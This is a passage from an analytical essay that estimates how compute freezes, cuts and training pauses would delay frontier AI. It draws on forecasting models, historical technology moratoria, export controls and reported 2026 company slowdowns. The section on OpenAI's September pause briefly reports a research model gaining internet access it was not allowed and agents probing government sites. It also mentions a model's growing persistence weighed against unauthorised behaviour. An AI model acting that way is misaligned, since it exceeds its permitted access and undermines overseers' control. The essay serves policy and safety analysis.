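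Research effort is X multiplied by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. AI gradually takes over these tasks too. Research effort improves the company's methods according to the same kind of equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, in which new ideas get harder to find. Better methods produce better models, which do more of the next round of research.

Whitfill and colleagues' equations rule out acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, but the AI Futures Model allows it if AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In 38% of simulations with the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, chose in 2025, taste improved fast enough that a freeze on compute would not stop progress from accelerating.

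### Parameters and milestone dates

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) states that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. One of the most important parameters for simulating a pause is how much research slows when a company has less compute for experiments. The estimate comes from a poll of AI researchers, whose answers suggest that ten times as much experiment compute would multiply research effort by about 2.5. Few of these researchers are likely to have experienced a tenfold change in compute while everything else stayed the same, so their answers are partly guesses too.

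To predict when Automated Coder will arrive, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute it requires. The original version made this estimate by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

For the method based on programmers, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. The starting figure is very uncertain. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were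 too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times in an internal survey.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median for top-expert-dominating AI was less than two and a half years away. With parameters from Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, the full model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030. Halstead lowered this to 60% because the model seemed overconfident. The group now says its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they can serve as the expected dates if there is no pause.

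### Capability as a stock

The original model multiplied all the training compute a company had ever used by the current efficiency of its methods. This works reasonably well while compute grows smoothly, but not when a rule suddenly removes most of it.

Suppose a company loses 90% of its R&D compute. A simulation that divides the company's cumulative compute by ten exaggerates the slowdown, because capability drops tenfold overnight even though the company still has its best AI model and can keep training it. A simulation that slows only the growth of cumulative compute understates the slowdown. It applies each new method immediately to all the computation the company has ever done, including training runs finished years ago, so the cut seems to slow progress by half or less.

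The revised version treats capability as something that training adds to:

dM/dt = T × A

M is the effective compute built into the company's best model, T is the training compute it uses per year, and A is the efficiency of its methods. If M is 100 and training adds 20 a month, a tenfold cut in T reduces the addition to 2 a month but doesn't reduce the existing 100. Better methods make new training more productive but don't improve training the company has already done.

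The model in effect treats all training as one continuous run. Real companies sometimes start again from scratch, for instance to use a new design, and doing that with a tenth of the compute would be very slow. So a real cut would probably slow a company somewhat more than the model predicts.

### A tenfold cut in R&D compute

A 2026 analysis with the revised model compared freezing a company's R&D compute once it has reached a given milestone with cutting that compute to a tenth and holding it there. The company takes about six times as long to reach later milestones with the cut as with the freeze, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

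Freezing a company's compute already slows its progress compared with letting that compute keep growing. A tenfold cut therefore makes progress more than six times slower than it would be under normal growth.

The sixfold figure follows approximately from a short derivation. Let g be the growth rate of capability. Dividing the previous equation by M gives

g = T × A / M

On the day of the cut, T falls by 90%, so g does too. g then moves gradually towards the growth rate of A, because with T fixed, only better methods can make each month's training more productive than the last. Methods improve at the rate R / A^β, where R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

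Now compare the frozen company with the cut one at the same level of capability, after both growth rates have settled. Call the ratio of their growth rates N. M is the same for both and T is ten times smaller for the company with the cut, so the equation for g requires its methods to be better by a factor of 10/N. Those methods are harder to improve, by a factor of (10/N)^β. The company also has less research effort, by a factor of k. Its growth rate is therefore lower by

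N = k × (10/N)^β

which rearranges to

N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If ideas don't get harder to find, β is zero and N equals k, so the slowdown equals the loss of research effort. If β is very large, N approaches 10, because methods hardly improve for either company and progress depends on the raw amount of training.

The value of k depends on who does the research. The poll gives 2.5 for the loss of experiments today. Once AI coders are plentiful, experiments are almost the only limit on research, and the exponent of 0.65 in the model's formula gives a k of about 4.5. A cut would also leave fewer chips to run AI researchers on, and a rough estimate that includes this effect gives about 5.6. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a range of 0.3 to 1 for β. The following slowdowns are new calculations that use these values in the formula.

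| Fall in research effort (k) | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 4.5 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| 5.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

*How many times slower a company progresses after a tenfold cut than with frozen compute.*

The table covers nearly the same range as the simulations. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, k would be 3.2 and, with β at 0.6, the slowdown would be about 4.9. That is more than the 3.2 in Gan's own model, which leaves out the direct loss of training.

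In the simulations, N depends little on the capability level at which the cut takes place. With the other parameters at their medians, N is between 5.2 and about 6, and it is about 5 for a cut two years before Automated Coder. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of algorithmic progress, which has been hard to measure for the same reasons that released models are hard to compare.

### Freezes that start earlier or later

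The start date matters much more for a freeze. A member of the group simulated a halt to all growth in training and experiment compute, using Kokotajlo's parameters from early 2026. Without a freeze, Automated Coder arrived in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. (Superintelligence is a stronger milestone than top-expert-dominating AI, and requires AI to be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.)

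| Growth in compute stops | Automated Coder arrives | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| At the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| At the start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

With the 2029 freeze, Automated Coder arrived about 2.2 years after the freeze began instead of 1.2, and the takeoff that followed took about three times as long. With the 2027 freeze, the wait for Automated Coder was about four times as long as normal.

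The fourfold figure combines two effects of freezing compute. The first is on algorithmic progress, which normally provides roughly half of overall progress. Growth in experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and growth in human staff for the rest. When compute stops growing, algorithmic progress therefore slows gradually towards 30% of its normal rate, averaging about half over the first twelve years. The second effect is that training runs stop getting larger, which removes the other half of overall progress. Together, these leave overall progress at about a quarter of its normal rate. A company frozen in 2029 has two more years' worth of chips and is much closer to Automated Coder, so it has less progress left to make at the slower rate.

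These freezes never end, and a twelve-month freeze would cost much less than the table might suggest. In the 2029 case, the company makes 1.2 years of normal progress in 2.2 years, or about 55% of normal speed. At that speed, it would be five or six months behind after a year. The 2027 case gives a similar figure for the first year, because methods would still be improving almost as fast as before and the company would mainly lose the contribution of larger runs. (Both figures are new calculations.)

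The simulated freeze probably removes too little compute growth. In the model's inputs, experiment compute grows about threefold a year, slowing to twofold by 2030, whereas OpenAI's chip stock has been growing about fourfold a year. The developers last updated those inputs in December 2025, and Halstead has since come to expect more investment than the inputs imply.

### Compute floors and older research models

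The AI Futures Project has also simulated its proposed compute floors of 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which leave the equivalent of 10% for capabilities research. In the simulation, the floors take effect at the Automated Coder milestone, and most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability levels. The group considers this a drawback because it would prefer the extra time later, when AI is more dangerous and more useful for safety research. Starting the floors earlier lengthens the period before Automated Coder but lengthens the takeoff by less.

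A nine-month deployment lag on the AI models that companies use for research leads to faster progress than the compute floors at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. When even the newest model helps only a little, using an older one slows research very little. In a fast takeoff, a nine-month-old model is far behind the best, so the lag removes much more of the help that AI would have provided. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up research much would therefore expect the lag to have little effect.

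### Twelve months of restriction

If a tenfold compute cut makes progress six times slower than with frozen compute, a twelve-month cut would allow at most about two months of frozen-compute progress (80% interval: 1.5 to 3.4 months). Since progress with frozen compute is already slower than normal, the company would be at least ten months behind when the rule ended, or at least eight and a half using the 3.4-month figure. These and the other figures for twelve-month rules are new calculations.

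The delay is probably closer to eleven months. Progress is ten times slower immediately after the cut, and a year isn't long enough for better methods to make up much of the difference. The table applies the equation for M to four rules, using the values from the earlier calculations: compute grows fivefold a year, methods improve 3.5-fold a year, and β is 1.

| Rule in force for twelve months | Delay when it ends, in months |
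|---|---|
| R&D compute stops growing | 4.7 |
| Capabilities research limited to a fifth of its usual share of compute | 7.5 |
| R&D compute falls tenfold and stays there | 10.8 |
| All training and experiments stop | 12 |

The limit of a fifth approximates the compute floors for a company that would otherwise use half its compute for capabilities research, because the floors would cut that share to the equivalent of 10%. The floors are percentages, so the company's research compute still grows as new chips arrive. With fivefold growth over the year, it returns to its original level by the end. A rule that fixed the amount of research compute instead of the share would cause a longer delay.

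Whitfill and colleagues' equations gave a delay of 8.6 months for the freeze, nearly twice as long. In their model, capability depends on the size of the company's latest run, so another run of the same size adds nothing by itself. In the revised AI Futures Model, another year of training at the same rate keeps improving the same AI model. Companies both train new models from scratch and give existing ones more reinforcement learning, so the delay from a freeze would probably fall between the two figures.

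AI alone already makes progress an estimated 1.7 times as fast. If the extra 0.7 has been doubling every five months, the rate Kokotajlo estimates for coding, models from nine months earlier would contribute only 0.2. By this rough calculation, the nine-month lag would cut progress to about 70% of its current speed, and a year of the rule would leave the company about three and a half months behind. Coding may be a poor guide to the rest of research, and the lag would slow the company more if AI's contribution kept growing.

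The lasting part of each delay depends on how quickly the company recovers its compute, as in the catch-up formula. After a tenfold cut, the company would have many chips that it could return to research.

### Objections to the model

METR simplified the AI Futures Model out of dissatisfaction with its complexity. The original has 33 parameters, and changing one of them can move the predicted date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. A computational physicist had similarly criticized the AI Futures group's earlier timelines model because many curves fit the same few data points and lead to very different dates.

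The developers accept that the time-horizon method has serious weaknesses, so they added the other two. All three methods now give similar dates for Automated Coder. This is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the parameters for all three and acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

METR's version has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. Methods improve according to

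dA/dt = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

where L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do half of them, human labour goes twice as far. The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. METR concludes that the original model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

The simpler model also supports the estimate for a tenfold cut. Its ranges for α and ζ imply that research effort would fall by a factor of 3.3 to 7.6, which gives an N of about 4 to 9. This calculation doesn't use the disputed time-horizon parameter, which mainly affects how much effective compute Automated Coder requires, and therefore when that milestone is reached.

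It is harder to say whether AI systems doing research could make up for lost compute. Two versions of the analysis in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gave different answers. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected that the time experiments take would limit progress even with abundant AI labour. They also thought AI could learn much more from the same chips by designing better experiments, catching bugs, stopping failed runs early and choosing problems that need only small tests. Their guesses for the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times.

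Lifland agrees that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could move towards research that needs less compute, and that the model leaves this out. A company facing a tenfold cut would have an especially strong reason to do so. This would lower k, but over twelve months it would hardly change the delay. Even if research effort didn't fall, a company with a tenth of its usual training compute would still be about ten and a half months behind. Switching to research that needs less compute matters much more when restrictions last several years.

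Nobody can properly check the model against the past. METR notes that AI did very little AI research before 2025, so there is almost no earlier record of the effect that matters most. The AI Futures Project has instead graded *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, and found that progress was roughly 70–90% as fast as predicted. That is a respectable result for a forecast of normal progress, but it is little evidence of how well the model predicts the effects of a cut, since no leading company has lost nine-tenths of its R&D compute.

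The model also leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, which could speed up a long takeoff, and shortages of training data, which Lifland expects would slow progress a little. Some steps in research may take a fixed amount of time however capable the AI is. Halstead allows for this by giving a quarter of simulations a minimum takeoff of six months. The developers overlooked one such step, the time it takes to train a model with new methods, until they added it in August, and they suspect there are others.

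## The historical record of halted and resumed technologies

The models give different estimates of how quickly a company would recover from a pause, and no AI company has been through a pause that could show which estimate is right. Wars, treaties and worries about laboratory accidents have halted work on other technologies, which later resumed. Some of these cases show whether progress quickly caught up with its old trend, and others show how long official pauses last.

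### A search for catch-up growth

In December 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts published *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, which found no examples. It uses a database of 135 series, most of them tracking a technology's cost and output over time, and 21 AI Impacts case studies, which mostly track only record performances. Heninger looked at several hundred graphs in all.

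Heninger counted a graph as an example only if it showed a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend line. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as regulation or war. The later growth had to come from an input that had improved during the pause, as chips would during an AI pause. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

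The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other uses. Drivers set no new record until 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Jet engines had improved greatly by then, but private buyers could rarely get one until after 1958. Speeds rose very quickly for two years but never quite reached the 1920–1940 trend line before progress stopped again. Heninger notes that even the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars, and that someone might have used a jet engine sooner if more had been at stake.

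Progress in optical cables returned to its old trend after a pause, but the pause had a technical cause. Engineers had to make three changes at once to get from the third generation of cables to the fourth, while most earlier steps had needed one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth as each design reached its limits and a new one replaced it.

The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. During the ban, manufacturing in general improved and other countries kept producing alcohol. Heninger found no usable data on production costs. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price, though consumption also depends on taxes and habits.

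Nuclear power was getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. If costs had kept falling at their 1963–1966 rate, reactors would now be about a million times cheaper. Advocates of looser rules expect costs to fall only about tenfold. Governments never lifted the rules, so this figure shows only what people expect, and Heninger doubts that the earlier trend would have lasted even without the stricter rules.

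Naval treaties limited warship building between the world wars, and the US Navy grew enormously in the 1940s. A country at war builds warships whatever its earlier treaties allowed, so this growth is poor evidence that shipbuilding catches up after limits end.

Heninger concludes that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if governments lifted the ban at all. One suggested reason is that even a temporary ban makes investors and skilled staff doubt a technology's future. Investors can return quickly, but people who have changed careers may not.

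The search would probably have missed a recovery from a twelve-month pause, because a series that includes only record performances often goes a year without a new record. A technology could also make up most of the lost time without fully returning to its trend. The study is therefore better evidence about interruptions of many years.

### Inputs that keep improving

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objects that many technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, and a pause stops that research. AI may depend more on compute, which would keep getting cheaper.

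The study's answer is that a pause would also slow progress in chips, because AI companies are among the biggest buyers of graphics chips and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips. Jet engine makers, by contrast, didn't need orders from racing drivers. Existing chip contracts make this answer much weaker for a twelve-month pause than for one of several years.

Land speed is also the only case in the study where an outside event stopped progress while the main input clearly kept improving, and the only one where growth was faster afterwards. That fits the commenter's view better than the study's one-word summary, "No." Still, the better engines could not raise the record until someone had built a car around them, and about five years passed between the first private sales of jet engines and the first jet-powered record.

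### How long official pauses lasted

The best-known pauses are a poor sample because historians have little to write about when a pause ends on time and causes no argument, so the famous cases may exaggerate how often pauses overrun. Technologies that never restarted are also easy to miss. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of technologies that once seemed inevitable, and *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* counts nuclear power as a long-term pause. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), writers on AI often turn to nuclear history because they expect AI to be just as transformative, but a similar impact wouldn't make a training run much like a bomb test.

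In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. One type could have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. For most other work with animal DNA, they asked only for careful thought. They set no end date for the pause but proposed an international conference for early 1975.

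Every researcher complied with the voluntary moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that research could proceed under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules 16 months later. They required special laboratories for some experiments and a weakened strain of bacteria for others. About one in 100 million of these bacteria would survive outside the laboratory.

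In January 2012, 39 bird flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day halt on experiments that would make the H5N1 virus more transmissible in mammals, after two teams had made it spread through the air between ferrets (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). They extended the halt and ended it after a year, on the grounds that some countries now had suitable conditions for the work. NIH published its new funding rules a month later.

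**Gain-of-function research** gives a virus or other organism new or stronger properties. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The accompanying review was "intended to take 12 months", according to the US health department's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). But the pause would end only when the government adopted a new policy.

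Advisers delivered their recommendations after 19 months. The government took another 19 months to turn them into a policy, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause that December. Tests on natural viruses and computer modelling continued throughout, and agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause initially affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

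The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, after President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The halt continued without a treaty until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed two weeks later. Weapons design had continued during the halt, and France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960.

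The European Union unofficially halted approvals of new **genetically modified (GM) crops** between October 1998 and May 2004, although products approved earlier stayed legal. In 1999 several governments said they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients. Approvals resumed once those rules were in force. By then, the United States and other exporters had complained to the World Trade Organization.

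| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | What could continue | What ended it | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | None set; conference due early in 1975 | 7 months | All but two types of experiment | Agreement at the conference on strict rules | Rapid growth by the late 1970s |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012–13 | 60 days | 12 months | Other H5N1 research | The researchers' own declaration | Resumed, then partly stopped again in 2014 |
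| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Review due to take 12 months | 38 months | Tests on natural viruses, modelling, urgent work | A new funding policy | Very few projects |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | 12 months | 34 months | Weapons design | Soviet tests | Record number of tests in 1962 |
| GM crop approvals in the EU, 1998–2004 | None set | 67 months | Products already approved | New labelling and tracing rules | Imports resumed; hardly any new crops for farmers |

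The three pauses with a stated length lasted roughly three to six times as long as planned, but none had an end date set by law. The bird-flu researchers had promised a pause they could extend, the 12 months for gain-of-function research was a target for the review, and Eisenhower's offer could be renewed. A pause that expired automatically by law might end closer to its planned date. The recombinant DNA moratorium, which depended on a conference with an approximate date, ended about when its organisers had intended.

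### The pace of work afterwards

Gain-of-function research didn't surge when its funding returned, though some researchers were ready. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that a Wisconsin group had been identifying important mutations without using live virus and now planned to test how they affect the virus's ability to multiply. But officials reviewed only four projects while the new policy was active, according to *Research Reviews* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Two of these had been stopped by the pause in 2014 and regained funding in 2019, more than a year after the pause ended. Reviewers rejected the riskiest parts of the other two.

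For the two restored projects, the delay was therefore longer than the pause. A similar review could slow AI companies if a government had to approve each large training run before they could resume it. But the researchers depended on government grants, so officials could hold them back by withholding funds, whereas AI companies have their own revenue, investors and chips.

Recombinant DNA research grew quickly. The number of NIH projects involving genetic manipulation rose from 546 in 1978 to 1,588 in 1982, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Government Funding of Basic and Applied Research*. NIH staff identified these projects by keyword, so the counts include some that didn't use recombinant DNA. NIH had relaxed its rules in January 1979, after experiments with the most widely used bacterium caused no harm, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy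 over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The method was only about two years old when the moratorium began, so it had no long-run trend to return to. The National Library of Medicine says the moratorium slowed progress "briefly", which is plausible for a seven-month halt to some experiments but is not a measurement.

An earlier halt at a single laboratory hardly slowed the field. Paul Berg's group at Stanford was a leader in the new methods when other scientists persuaded him to cancel a plan to put tumour-virus genes into bacteria. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) dates the decision to early 1972. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had inserted working antibiotic-resistance genes into bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* concludes that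 such breakthroughs eclipsed the group's moratorium.

The EU resumed approving GM products for import but approved few new crops for farmers to grow. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* notes that Europe now imports many GM products and grows a single GM crop. Public opposition outlasted the halt, so ending the halt did little to bring back cultivation.

Nuclear testing rebounded most strongly after its halt, and the countries involved had incentives most like those of AI companies. Each side feared that the other would get ahead, and both had kept designing weapons they couldn't test. The world's nuclear powers carried out about 55 tests in 1957 and 116 in 1958, as they hurried to finish before the halt. They carried out 71 in 1961, nearly all in the last four months, and 178 in 1962, the most in any year.

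Whether the resumed nuclear tests made up for the lost time depends on the baseline year. About 250 tests took place from 1959 to 1962, slightly more than four years of testing at the 1957 rate would have produced, but only a little over half of what four years at the 1958 rate would have. The number of tests also does not measure how much weapons improved.

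## Slowdowns observed in AI from chip export controls to the 2026 training delays

AI depends on chips in a way those technologies did not, so slowdowns within AI should be better evidence. US export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips for four years. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of its training.

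### Chip controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has changed the rules several times and sometimes let Nvidia sell weaker chips there. Chinese companies can still train the largest models their chips allow, hire researchers and publish their methods, so the controls are more like a reduction in available compute than a pause in training.

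Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity (roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents against 1.5 million). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

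A fourteenfold gap in compute corresponds to about 20 months of growth at the recent rate for frontier training runs, or about 27 months at the slower rate for the largest data centres.

The gap in capability seems to be much shorter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that US companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". Amodei has a stake in the question, since he supports the export controls and his company competes with Chinese ones. But Lifland (2026), who disagrees with much of Amodei's essay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also thinks the US lead falls far short of "many years".

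It is tempting to conclude that chips matter less than people think. Whitfill and colleagues' model shows why that doesn't follow. If training runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, a leading company's effective compute grows 17.5-fold. A company with equally good methods and a fourteenth of the compute would then be

12 × ln 14 / ln 17.5

or about 11 months behind. The answer is 14 months if methods improve twofold a year and 9 months if they improve sixfold. (These are new calculations.) Amodei's range is therefore roughly what the model predicts for companies that are short of chips but not of ideas.

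The match only weakly supports the model, because the gap in training compute is very uncertain. Epoch AI compared two sites, and the size of a site doesn't show how much computation went into any particular AI model. Chinese companies can also use chips they stockpiled before the rules tightened, buy smuggled ones or rent computing power abroad. If these sources gave a company a fifth of the leader's compute instead of a fourteenth, the model's predicted lag would be 6.7 months, which is also within Amodei's range.

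### Following is easier than leading

Chinese companies have good methods partly because others publish theirs. Muon, for example, reached them from the NanoGPT speedrun without any chip exports. They can also distil US models to get some of the benefit of large training runs without doing the runs themselves.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have recently made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result. If so, the capability gap should widen even if the compute gap stays the same. How much it widens would give a rough idea of how much distillation had been helping, though other things would be changing too.

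Distillation is the biggest obstacle to using the export controls as evidence about a pause. Chinese companies could train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, but a pause that covered every frontier company would leave nobody ahead to copy. A shortage of chips has therefore probably hurt Chinese companies less than it would hurt a company at the frontier. The Chinese experience is better evidence of how quickly a rival could catch up with a paused leader.

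The controls also changed the supply of chips in ways that a training pause would not. They kept Nvidia's best products out of China, which gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei and gave Huawei a reason to expand. A company under a training pause could keep using its existing suppliers.

It is also impossible to observe how Chinese AI would have progressed without export controls. Chinese companies might have trailed American ones in 2026 anyway, and comparing the gap with 2022 is difficult because models have improved so much that few tests are informative for both years. The controls provide evidence that companies with far fewer chips can stay within about a year of the frontier when they can learn from the leaders, but not enough to determine how many months the shortage itself has delayed Chinese companies.

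### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The models returned 19 days later, on 1 July.

The order restricted access to the models and left Anthropic free to train new ones. Judged only by the models on sale, the frontier moved backwards for 19 days, but the company kept everything it had learned from building the withdrawn models. Any effect on later models would have been indirect, through lost revenue or less data from customers' sessions. The withdrawal might have freed some chips for research, although many customers probably switched to Anthropic's older models.

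The loss of revenue can't have been very damaging. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives Anthropic's revenue as more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter and more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, about 40% above the second quarter's annual rate. The episode is a useful warning that a gap in releases needn't mean a gap in progress, but it provides no evidence of how long a training pause would delay AI.

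### OpenAI's August slowdown and September pause

OpenAI slowed its work twice in late summer 2026, both times because its safeguards had not kept up with what its models could do on computer networks. The two slowdowns were separate events, although news reports sometimes treat them as one.

In August OpenAI restricted several kinds of work at once. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

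The fullest account of the 2026 training delays is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. By then the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold with no start date, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Many research jobs involving Astra also had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

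"Two weeks" therefore describes only part of the slowdown. In *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal."

Research continued, however. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 6 September 2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI described the slowdown. This roughly matched the prediction of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who, according to 刘, expected new models to arrive soon and the pause to affect later releases.

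OpenAI paused training in September after a research model gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report from 27 September, counts this as the company's second pause in three months. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start around 20 September. The Associated Press dated the decision to 25 September, so either OpenAI stopped training several days before telling the public or the pause lasted less than a week.

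OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October. By then it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Dating the pause by the two announcements would give four weeks, about two and a half times the 11-day figure.

| Slowdown | Dates in 2026 | What stopped | What continued |
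|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | On hold on 18 August, with no start date | One run of reinforcement learning | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, September | About 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models | Service to customers |
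| Anthropic | November to at least January 2027 | Pretraining of the next model | Other research |

On 28 September, OpenAI decided to delay the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Unlike the September pause, which stopped training, this decision delayed a release. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by mid-November, when Epoch AI published tests of it.

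Customers had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, within about ten weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, despite a training pause and a withheld version in between. But OpenAI may have done much of the training before September, and the release dates don't show how much earlier GPT-6.2 Astra would otherwise have arrived.

### Other reasons for OpenAI to slow down

OpenAI was also short of chips. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was using up its computing power. A company this short of chips has an immediate use for any that a training pause frees, so moving them back to training afterwards may be difficult. The shortage could also have slowed research even without a pause.

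The new safeguards may matter for longer than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If that overhead applied to all its R&D compute, the same chips would do about a sixth less work, equivalent to losing nearly seven weeks of growth in a chip stock that quadruples each year. The real loss must be smaller because much of the computation in training isn't inference, but it continues for as long as the monitoring does, unlike the loss from a two-week pause.

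Some evidence suggests that progress slowed at OpenAI. In Naam's figures, the company's internal time horizon grew slowly between June and October 2026, a period that includes both pauses. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, too short to explain most of a four-month slowdown. The restrictions on individual research jobs lasted longer and could have contributed, as could a change in the kinds of work that staff gave to AI agents.

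### Anthropic's delayed training run

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Two months later he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei writes that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

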